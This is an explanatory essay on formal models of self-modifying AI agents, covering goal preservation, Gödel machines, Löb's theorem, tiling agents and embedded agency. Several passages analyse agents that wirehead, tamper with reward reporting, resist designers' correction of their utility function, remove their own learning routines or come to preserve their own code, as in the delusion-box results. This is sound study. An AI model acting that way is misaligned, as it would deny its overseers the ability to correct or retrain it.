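| Realistic | Q = E[uₜ + γV^πₜ₊₁] | its present goal | its future policy |

Suppose a delivery robot scores 0.6 a step by its present goal. It could switch to a trivial goal that gives the top score of 1 to anything that happens. It would then wander about and deliver a parcel only by luck, which would score 0.1 a step by the old goal. With a discount of 0.9, a constant score of c a step is worth

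c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c

Counting from the first step after the decision, the three agents value the options as follows.

| Agent | Keep the old goal | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | switch |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keep |

The hedonistic agent switches because it judges the switch by the new goal. The ignorant agent judges by the old goal but expects to keep delivering parcels after the switch, so it sees no difference. Only the realistic agent foresees that it would wander after switching, and it counts that as a loss.

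Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, it is optimal after any history to always select the utility function that gives 1 to everything, because no score can be higher. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. It sets its utility to 1 forever and stops caring about chess. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

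The theorem about the ignorant agent assumes that the scores, the expected inputs and all the available policies don't depend on past modifications. Installing a different policy then makes no difference to the value the agent calculates, so an optimal ignorant agent may modify itself at any step or not at all. It might damage its own circuits because it doesn't expect the damage to affect what it does.

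The theorem about the realistic agent is a formal version of Omohundro's argument. If modification-independence holds and the starting policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then after any sequence of inputs, the agent's current policy does just as well by the original utility function as the starting policy would.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some possible input. That input has a positive probability, so installing the successor has a lower expected score than keeping the starting policy, and an optimal agent won't do it. Any successor the agent installs will therefore act optimally at the next step, and the same argument applies to that successor's choice.

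A realistic agent can still change itself a great deal. It can install faster code that makes the same decisions, or a policy with terrible instructions for situations that will never arise. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the program that reports whether it has won.

Designers don't always want an agent to keep its original goal. If they made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because trying them usually lowers its expected score.

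### Changes that the agent does not choose

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) presents an earlier version of the preservation result, which Hibbard first published in 2012. His agent also chooses an action and its next policy together. He assumes that the environment can reach the agent only through its inputs and actions, that the agent has enough computing power to calculate the values exactly, and that it changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Under these assumptions, the agent never modifies itself.

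The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. An ignorant agent that keeps its present policy whenever two options tie is also safe, even though it doesn't know what a modification would do to it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't need a rule for ties because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

Hibbard distinguishes the changes an agent chooses from those built into its definition. An agent can't use its present model of the world to discover that a different one would predict better, because evaluating models this way assumes that the present model's probabilities are correct. It has to compare how well each model fits what has already happened. Hibbard therefore makes updating the model part of the agent's definition instead of an action the agent chooses for its utility.

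Utility functions can change in the same way. In Hibbard's proposed design, the agent calculates its utility function from a learned model of human values, so the function changes as the model improves and as humanity changes. The agent doesn't choose these changes, but if it can foresee one, it may have a reason to interfere. Hibbard describes this as an inconsistency between the utility function and its definition.

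The violinist's change of goals looks more like an update of this kind than a choice. She came to care about teaching by doing it, without first being offered it as a new goal. A proof that a rational agent would refuse to install a new goal doesn't apply directly to someone whose goals change through what she does and learns.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that can rewrite nearly everything about itself, provided it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its hardware follows a fixed rule:

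s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Here s is the machine's whole internal state, Env is the state of the environment, and F is the hardware's transition function. If the hardware is a Turing machine, F contains its rule table. The software is part of s. It starts with two parts, one that interacts with the world, perhaps by an ordinary learning method, and one that searches for proofs.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards of actions, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. The software can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that any program can obtain its own text. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem":

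utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on as before

When the machine finds such a proof and still has time to act on it, it runs the new program, which may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher. It can't alter parts of the state reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, and F stays the same.

Schmidhuber's main theorem shows that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine will not miss a better improvement by adopting the first small one it finds. "Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search, so its utility includes the value of every better program the searcher might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the new program's utility depends on how that program will rewrite itself.

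The machine need not calculate either utility exactly. If it finds a way to make part of the proof searcher twice as fast, it may be easy to prove that the gain outweighs the few moments needed to install the change. Small changes are often easier to justify than complete rewrites. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the agent's fridge is empty at 8:00 pm and the shops close at 8:30. The agent doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and choose the route on the way.

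The machine may replace its own utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. A delivery robot might prove that it would deliver more parcels if it aimed only to keep its van full, because that goal takes much less computing. The machine could never adopt the trivial goal from the earlier example, because switching to it scores 1 by the old goal, while keeping the old goal scores 6.

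Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time or memory to find one. Some environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any target theorem. The machine would then never change its original software, however poor that software was.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' theorem is about an agent that always takes the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly optimal. It defines an ε-optimizer as an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible.

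A small error at the start can allow a large one later. If the agent will lose an amount δ from step t onwards, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent is within ε of the best at step 1 as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. It can't be more than the highest possible total, which is 1/(1 − γ). The bound on the expected loss from step t onwards is therefore

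min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it grows as follows.

| Step | Bound on the loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. Suppose one action scores 1 and the other scores 0, and at every step the agent installs the next policy in a long sequence. The first 44 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action, so the agent scores 0 at every step from 45 onwards. But valued at step 1, this loss is only about 0.097, so the agent counts as nearly optimal.

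Other kinds of imperfection don't have this effect. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which comes to 0.2 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. If its probabilities are wrong by up to ε instead, the bound is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 1.65 for the same numbers. Neither bound grows with time, and nor does the one for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. Such an agent is slightly mistaken about what is best, but it rejects any successor that would do worse by its own standards, so its mistakes don't build up.

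Tětek and colleagues note that these are worst cases and that real agents may do better. They also point out that the deterioration doesn't matter to someone who cares as little about the distant future as the discount implies, though it does matter if the designers care about the distant future and added the discount only to make the calculations manageable. The bound grows faster with heavier discounting, doubling about every 7 steps when γ is 0.9 and about every 69 steps when γ is 0.99.

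Part of the contrast with agents that can't modify themselves comes from the definitions. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that stays within ε of the best from every point in its life. A single fixed policy could also take the good action for 44 steps and the bad one afterwards, and at step 1 it would be just as close to optimal as the self-modifying agent. The later bad actions are possible because the guarantee covers only the start of the agent's life, and self-modification is one way they can come about.

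### When does an agent endorse its future self?

An agent can have a reason to change itself even if it never makes mistakes and doesn't want to change its goal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

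Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that considers only its situation at that point will refuse. Before the toss, though, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, while a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. If the agent could edit itself before the toss, it would give itself the disposition to pay. This would change how it chooses, but it would still want money just as much.

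This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. The theorem assumes modification-independence, which excludes environments like this one, where Omega's payment depends on what the agent's installed policy would do in a situation that never arises.

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. They look for conditions under which an agent always trusts its later selves. Their candidate is updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows this theory does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Such an agent pays Omega the $10, so it doesn't need to modify itself first.

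In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment is "fair", meaning that rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour. This is because, for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and the two do equally well in a fair environment.

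Omohundro's example of the marketer shows why fairness matters. If the marketer pays for advertising, the poor system can advertise and keep its old goal. But if the marketer inspects the system's code and pays only if its goal has actually changed, the environment is unfair in this sense, and the system may do better by changing its goal.

Demski and colleagues find their theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in advance never has to rely on a later decision. A realistic agent can't work out everything beforehand, so it has to trust its later self without knowing what that self will decide, much as someone trusts a doctor without predicting the diagnosis.

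Another version of updateless decision theory chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and it forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better by pressing red now, so it may end up with $5. It would gain from a modification that made it press green both times.

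Demski and colleagues prove that this version doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but they need several more assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and must not cause further modifications. The agent's separate decisions must already fit together. It must know that it will choose by the same method in future, though it need not know what it will choose. It must also estimate how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they count it as a weakness.

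They describe these results as mathematical sketches. Even if correct, the theorems show only that the agent has no positive preference for changing itself. It might be indifferent, in which case the theorems don't rule out a change.

### Can reflection improve a goal?

Omohundro's argument is strongest for an agent that already has a complete utility function and judges every option by it, but he doesn't think all systems start out this way. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argues that a self-improving system will first want to clarify its goals. If its designers want it to play both chess and checkers, it has to decide how much each game matters before it can choose between them. This is a modest kind of reflection, and the system's existing goals don't determine the result because they don't specify how to weight the two games.

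Contradictory goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose the machine whose preferences among three fruits go in a circle will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. After three swaps it has its original fruit and three fewer pennies. It has a good reason to drop one of its preferences, but the preferences don't determine which one. We can't argue for preserving the machine's goal until it has dropped one.

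People who think that reflection can improve goals often mean that a person's present goal may be a fallible attempt to get at something deeper. Someone who wants to do what is truly worthwhile, and thinks this means giving concerts, could discover that she was wrong. Her deeper goal would stay the same, and her idea of how to achieve it would improve. A realistic agent would welcome such a discovery, as long as its utility function rewarded what was truly worthwhile and not just concerts. This view is compatible with Omohundro's, but the two differ over which of a person's goals is the final one.

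The conflict is real only if reflection can give an agent a reason to adopt a goal that none of its existing goals supports. That requires a standard outside the agent's goals, such as a moral truth that can motivate it whatever it wants. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* avoids relying on such a standard. An agent that believes some act is wrong might have a reason to avoid becoming an agent that will do it, but this reason can't support the usual argument for goal preservation, which is meant to hold whether or not there are moral truths.

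*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* instead challenges the preservation argument on its own terms. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. An agent that drops a goal will stop taking the means to it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. On this view, keeping a goal may well help the agent achieve it, but giving it up is not irrational.

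This works for a goal that simply fades, but it is less convincing when the agent chooses to drop the goal, as in Everitt and colleagues' model. The delivery robot still has its old goal while it is choosing, and by that goal one option is worth 6 and the other 1. If it picks the option worth 1, it fails to take the means to a goal it still has. One could reply that rationality doesn't require an agent to care about what happens after its goal is gone. The dispute is then about how far ahead a rational agent has to look, and Everitt and colleagues build an answer to that into the realistic value function. An engineer who gives a robot that value function will get a robot that protects its goal, whether or not we call that rational.

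Even a realistic agent protects its goal only while changing it would lead to a worse outcome by that goal. Suppose that in her twenties the violinist cared only about giving concerts. Years before the diagnosis, a change of goal would have meant giving up her career, so by her own standards she would have been right to resist it. Once the disease has made playing impossible, every future open to her scores zero by that goal. Taking up teaching or gardening is then no worse by the old standard, so the theorem allows both and gives her no reason to prefer either.

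## What are the limits of formal models of self-revising agents?

Because Everitt and colleagues had specified the design of a realistic agent, they could prove that it keeps its goal. No general test can determine from an agent's program, for every possible agent, whether it will ever change its goal, even though a fixed machine can represent all of these agents.

### Can anyone predict whether a goal will change?

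For any program p that needs no input, we can build a robot that stores A as its destination. At each tick, the robot takes a step towards its stored destination and runs one more step of p. If p ever halts, the robot permanently replaces A with B.

For any program p, we can design a robot that runs p and changes its goal if and only if p halts. Writing the robot's program is routine, because only p changes from one robot to the next. If a Turing machine could test whether any given robot will ever change its goal, it could determine whether any program halts by testing the corresponding robot. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, so none can carry out this test.

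The proof doesn't depend on hard cases about what counts as a change of goal. Someone who prefers the whole-history description would say that this robot has a single goal throughout. She would instead ask whether the robot will ever head for B, and the same argument shows that no general procedure can answer that question.

As with the halting problem, running a copy of the robot can confirm that it changes its goal, but can't in general confirm that it never does.

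Even for a single robot, we may be unable to prove whether its goal will change. Suppose p searches through everything that follows from the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, p never halts and the robot heads for A forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the robot will keep its goal. Stronger axioms could prove it for this robot, but there would be a similar robot for which they couldn't.

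For a finite-state agent, a search can determine whether any sequence of inputs changes its goal. The search marks the starting state, then repeatedly marks every state that some input leads to from a marked state, until it finds no new ones. For the three-state robot, it marks states 1, 2 and 3. The robot heads for B in state 2, so some sequence of inputs changes its goal. With n states and k possible inputs, the search needs at most n × k table look-ups. That can still be far too many, since a machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states.

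The search shows what could happen under some sequence of inputs, which may differ from what will happen. Suppose a machine beside the track runs p and sends one signal if p halts. The three-state robot will then change its goal if and only if p halts. Its table still has six entries, but its surroundings include a machine with an endless tape.

Designers can avoid the problem by building agents whose stability is easy to prove. If neither the instructions in a robot's program nor anything else can write to the place where it stores its destination, the destination will never change. The robot can still run p and report the result. A checker that approves an agent only when it finds such a proof will never approve an unstable one, but it will reject some agents that would have kept their goals, because no checker can approve all the stable agents and no others.

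More computing power doesn't remove this limit. Someone with an oracle for the halting problem could predict every robot described so far. But if robots could consult the same oracle, then by the same argument she couldn't predict all of them. The limit applies to any precise model in which an agent can run an arbitrary program, whether or not the model is defined in terms of Turing machines.

### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

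A question is undecidable if no Turing machine answers it correctly in every case. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that every truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its future behaviour, and that this distinguishes autonomous systems from all others. On Azadi's definition, an agent is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

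- its internal states don't depend only on its present input;
- its actions come partly from its own internal logic;
- it can read from its environment and write to it.

The proof turns such an agent into a universal machine. Its internal states represent the machine's control states, its internal logic acts as the transition function, and the environment serves as the tape. Deciding whether the agent ever reaches a halting state is then the halting problem.

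The three-state robot seems to be a counterexample. It responds to the same signal differently in different states, and it affects its surroundings by moving, so it appears to meet all three conditions. Its actions depend entirely on its design and past inputs, but excluding it for that reason would also exclude every deterministic machine, including the universal machine in the proof.

The proof works only because Azadi chooses the agent's internal logic to suit the task, so it shows that some agents that fit the definition are universal, not that all of them are. Adding the premise that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals closes this gap, because one such goal is to simulate a universal machine. But the three conditions don't guarantee that an autonomous agent meets this premise.

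The environment also has to supply an endless tape. A robot that drops pebbles on an endless path can have undecidable behaviour. If the robot has ten states and the path has only 20 places, each with room for one pebble, together they have 10 × 20 × 2²⁰ possible states, or about 210 million, and a computer could search them all. Azadi's criterion therefore makes the robot's autonomy depend on the length of the path.

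Undecidable behaviour doesn't guarantee autonomy either. No general algorithm can determine whether an interpreter will halt on whatever program its user supplies, but few people would call the interpreter autonomous.

Azadi also argues that undecidability leads to computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can work out a system's later states much faster than by running it. A counterexample is a slower version of the halting robot that carries out a step of p only at ticks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. We can find its state at tick 1,000,000 with only 20 steps of p and some arithmetic about its position, but whether it will ever change its goal is still undecidable.

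The paper acknowledges that it often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems lack. It also denies that AI systems, however complex, can have genuine agency. But a program with memory and a connection to its surroundings can meet the three conditions.

### Can an agent predict itself?

If a forecaster announces whether a robot will go to A or B, and the robot's program then sends it to the other place, the forecast will be wrong whichever place it names.

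Any forecaster would fail here, even an oracle or one with perfect knowledge of physics, because there are only two possible forecasts and each makes itself false. A violinist would defeat a friend's forecast in the same way if she took a teaching job just because the friend had told her she would refuse it. The limit therefore applies to anything that can read a forecast and act against it.

An agent can defy a forecast of its act only if the forecast reaches it in time. If the agent always does the opposite of what a forecaster announces, the forecaster can announce "A", write "B" in a sealed envelope, and be right. An agent that forecasts its own act can't hide the forecast from itself, so it can act against whatever it concludes. The program that simulates itself and reverses its own answer is also forecasting its own act, but it never gets a forecast because the simulation never finishes.

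Some contrary agents can be predicted if the forecast can be a probability. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability q that the robot will go to A, and the robot then goes to A with probability 1 − q. A forecast of ½ is correct. More generally, if the robot's probability of going to A varies continuously with q, at least one forecast is correct. But if the robot goes to B whenever q is at least ½ and to A otherwise, no forecast is correct, because its probability of going to A jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals q.

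An agent can still have a complete description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text, and the forum post *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* gives a machine a model of its whole future operation. At every step, the machine receives some input bits and random bits and produces some output bits. A short list of equations gives the probabilities for each tape square, the head and the output from what came before. The list is finite even though the tape and the future are endless, so it fits on the machine's starting tape, along with a description of that starting tape. The machine calculates only the values it needs from the equations.

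The post then tries to derive a contradiction from this machine. The machine outputs 00 while it is working, and 10 or 11 when it has an answer. Its program tries to calculate which answer it will give first, then chooses the less likely one. The calculation may never finish, in which case there is no first answer, and even an observer with unlimited computing power couldn't identify one. The post concludes that the problem lies in asking which answer comes first, and that the model is sound.

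A question about a particular moment, such as what the machine will output at step 1,000, always has a definite answer, or definite probabilities if chance is involved. If the machine is programmed to do the opposite of its own forecast at that step, the model still describes what happens, but the machine can't have the correct forecast before it acts.

Knowing its own program can also mislead an agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants only money and can take either $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof that taking the $5 will give it more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one, and the $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems bound to take the $10.

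The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof" in some formal system. Löb's theorem is that

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Let P be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

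Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would have happened. According to Demski and Garrabrant, making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do often doesn't help either. An agent might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, so it would always turn left.

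### Can an agent trust its successor?

Löb's theorem causes more trouble when an agent tries to replace itself with a better version. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The paper calls this "tiling" because the same design repeats from one generation to the next.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that would use the same axioms and follow the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since the successor's advantage is that it can find proofs the agent can't. So it tries a general argument:

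1. The successor will do b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So anything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's program. The Löbian obstacle arises at the second step. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. The agent therefore has to prove each action safe in advance, which is the task it was supposed to leave to the successor. It can't add a general rule to T that everything T proves is true, because applying that rule to the statement 0 = 1 would let T prove 0 = 1.

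An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the hundredth successor uses T₀, which has none of the added assumptions. A Gödel machine would seem to need a similar concession to approve a rewrite that keeps accepting proofs from the machine's own axioms.

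Another partial remedy restricts the environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that he and Benja Fallenstein had shown that certain agents that rely on proofs can approve similar successors, as long as they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Soares shows that causal graphs, which represent how variables affect one another, are one such environment if they have a particular structure.

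An agent could also accept less than proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. He didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Demski and colleagues try to do so with their theorems about trust, under strong assumptions.

The Löbian obstacle applies to any reasoner that relies only on formal proof, whether human or machine. Löb's theorem covers any formal system with enough arithmetic and axioms that a program can list. A mathematician who accepted only what followed from such a system, T, couldn't prove that colleagues who did the same were always right. In practice, mathematicians trust colleagues because of their track records and accept some risk of error, and a machine could do the same.

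### Where does the agent end?

In Hutter's model, neither the agent nor its environment can access the other's work tape. His ideal agent for this setting, AIXI, considers every program that might be producing its inputs. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts about 1,000 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops each program that fails to match its inputs and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. AIXI isn't computable, although every environment it considers is.

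The environment can affect AIXI only through AIXI's inputs, so nobody in the model can change its code. AIXI might learn that after a certain event its inputs go blank and its actions have no effect, which is something like expecting to die. But it plans as if the same rule will always choose its actions, so it can't consider that an engineer might install a different rule.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, weakened this separation in two stages. They first gave agents like AIXI a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and alters the inputs in any way the agent chooses. An agent that wants reward sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 for ever. It does this at the latest when it assigns the box's existence a probability above

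1 / (2 − r)

where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.6, this is about 0.71. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that wants knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because inputs of its own making teach it little about the world.

In the second stage, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. The agent proposes a program for its next step, and the environment returns the program that will run. In one simplified case, the only alternative to the reward-seeker's program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report a reward of 0. The reward-seeker can get a reward of 1 at every step while its own program is running, and it gets 0 otherwise. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, even though its designer did not specify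 survival as a goal.

Ring and Orseau present this as an argument from a special case. They also describe a danger for an agent that aims only to survive. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

In that model, an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this machine too, so that the environment carries out the agent's computation. They suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape as ordinary working memory.

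Let πₜ be what the agent's part of the world contains at step t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum covers every possible content πₜ, and ρ gives the probability of each. The utility function is u, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula has no separate term for the agent's actions, because the agent's calculations and their effects are part of what the world does. The designers choose only π₁, the agent's initial program, up to some maximum length.

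Orseau and Ring's example is a world like the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells that all follow one rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells and scores 1 for each step that a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small patterns called gliders cross the grid and may destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function need not appear anywhere inside the agent, so someone who knew the state of every cell in the agent might still not find the goal its designers chose for it.

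Orseau and Ring argue that an agent in this kind of world can in principle predict that people will one day give it new sensors or better code, whereas AIXI and the Gödel machine can't. They acknowledge that outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code with a proof that the code is better, but the machine would still have to accept the change.

In these embedded models, the unchanging rule belongs to the whole world. Let a be the state of the agent and e the state of everything else. A single rule F gives the next state of both:

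F(a, e) = (a′, e′)

Suppose an engineer opens a robot and changes its stored destination from A to B. The robot's program may contain no instruction for doing this, but F covers the change because the engineer is part of e. Here, Ashby's larger machine is the whole world. The robot's state alone doesn't determine its next state, but if we count everything in e that can affect the robot as an input, including the engineer's actions, we can again describe the robot as a machine with fixed rules.

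The limit in Hutter's model therefore comes from where he draws the boundary between agent and environment. AIXI has this limit even though no Turing machine can carry out its policy, while Orseau and Ring's model, whose world is a Turing machine, does not. Any precise model that lets the world affect an agent only through a fixed set of inputs leaves out whatever else can change the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She has no clearly defined input or output channels, is smaller than the world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same materials as everything around her.

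"Embedded Agency" is an informal survey of open problems, and it doesn't claim that they are impossible to solve. One problem is that Emmy, its example of an agent that is part of the world she reasons about, can't store even one complete and accurate description of that world. She therefore can't learn as AIXI does, by starting with all the candidate descriptions and discarding those that fail.

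Another problem is that an agent's goal may turn out not to fit the world, which is called an "ontological crisis". For example, a robot with orders to go to A might learn that A on its map is really two different places. Its utility function doesn't rank the two places, so the robot has to reinterpret its goal before it can pursue it. An embedded agent may also create parts with goals of their own. If it wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem to raise money for this, the subsystem may propose plans that make money but harm the world.

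*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal account of agents like Emmy. Its worlds can run any program, and every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a limited neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, which is one such world, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its eight neighbours, so its value after two steps depends on a block of 25 cells. An agent consists of a finite set of cells that store its internal state, plus cells for its inputs and outputs.

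One of their results shows that the usual separation between agent and environment is legitimate if the agent's input cells cover everything outside it that can affect it over a given number of steps. The agent is then equivalent to a policy with memory that acts on a partly hidden environment, so the ordinary model of an agent correctly describes part of a larger world.

A second result is that no such agent, however large, can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs, because its internal state occupies finitely many cells. AIXI avoids this limit only because it has unlimited capacity.

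They also propose a measure called interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest one that outputs x when given y. Interactivity is then

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The measure is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to describe. Kolmogorov complexity (K) isn't computable in general, so the paper uses prediction errors to approximate it. The paper proves that if an agent trying to maximise this approximate version of the measure ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have. A world with one unchanging rule can therefore contain an agent that does best by continuing to change. But the goal chosen in the paper rewards continued learning, so the theorem doesn't show that agents with other goals also have to keep changing.

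In the experiments, the agents observed only their own actions. Deep networks with a common nonlinear design couldn't sustain their interactivity, while deep linear networks could, and larger ones reached higher levels. These results compare learning methods on one artificial task, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

Lewandowski and colleagues identify an agent with a particular set of cells, which follow the same rule whatever they contain. If a glider destroys the pattern that made those cells an agent, the formal automaton still exists because the cells still follow the rule. If the pattern moves across the grid, it leaves the automaton's cells behind. The model can describe both events exactly, but we still have to decide which later pattern, if any, is the same agent.
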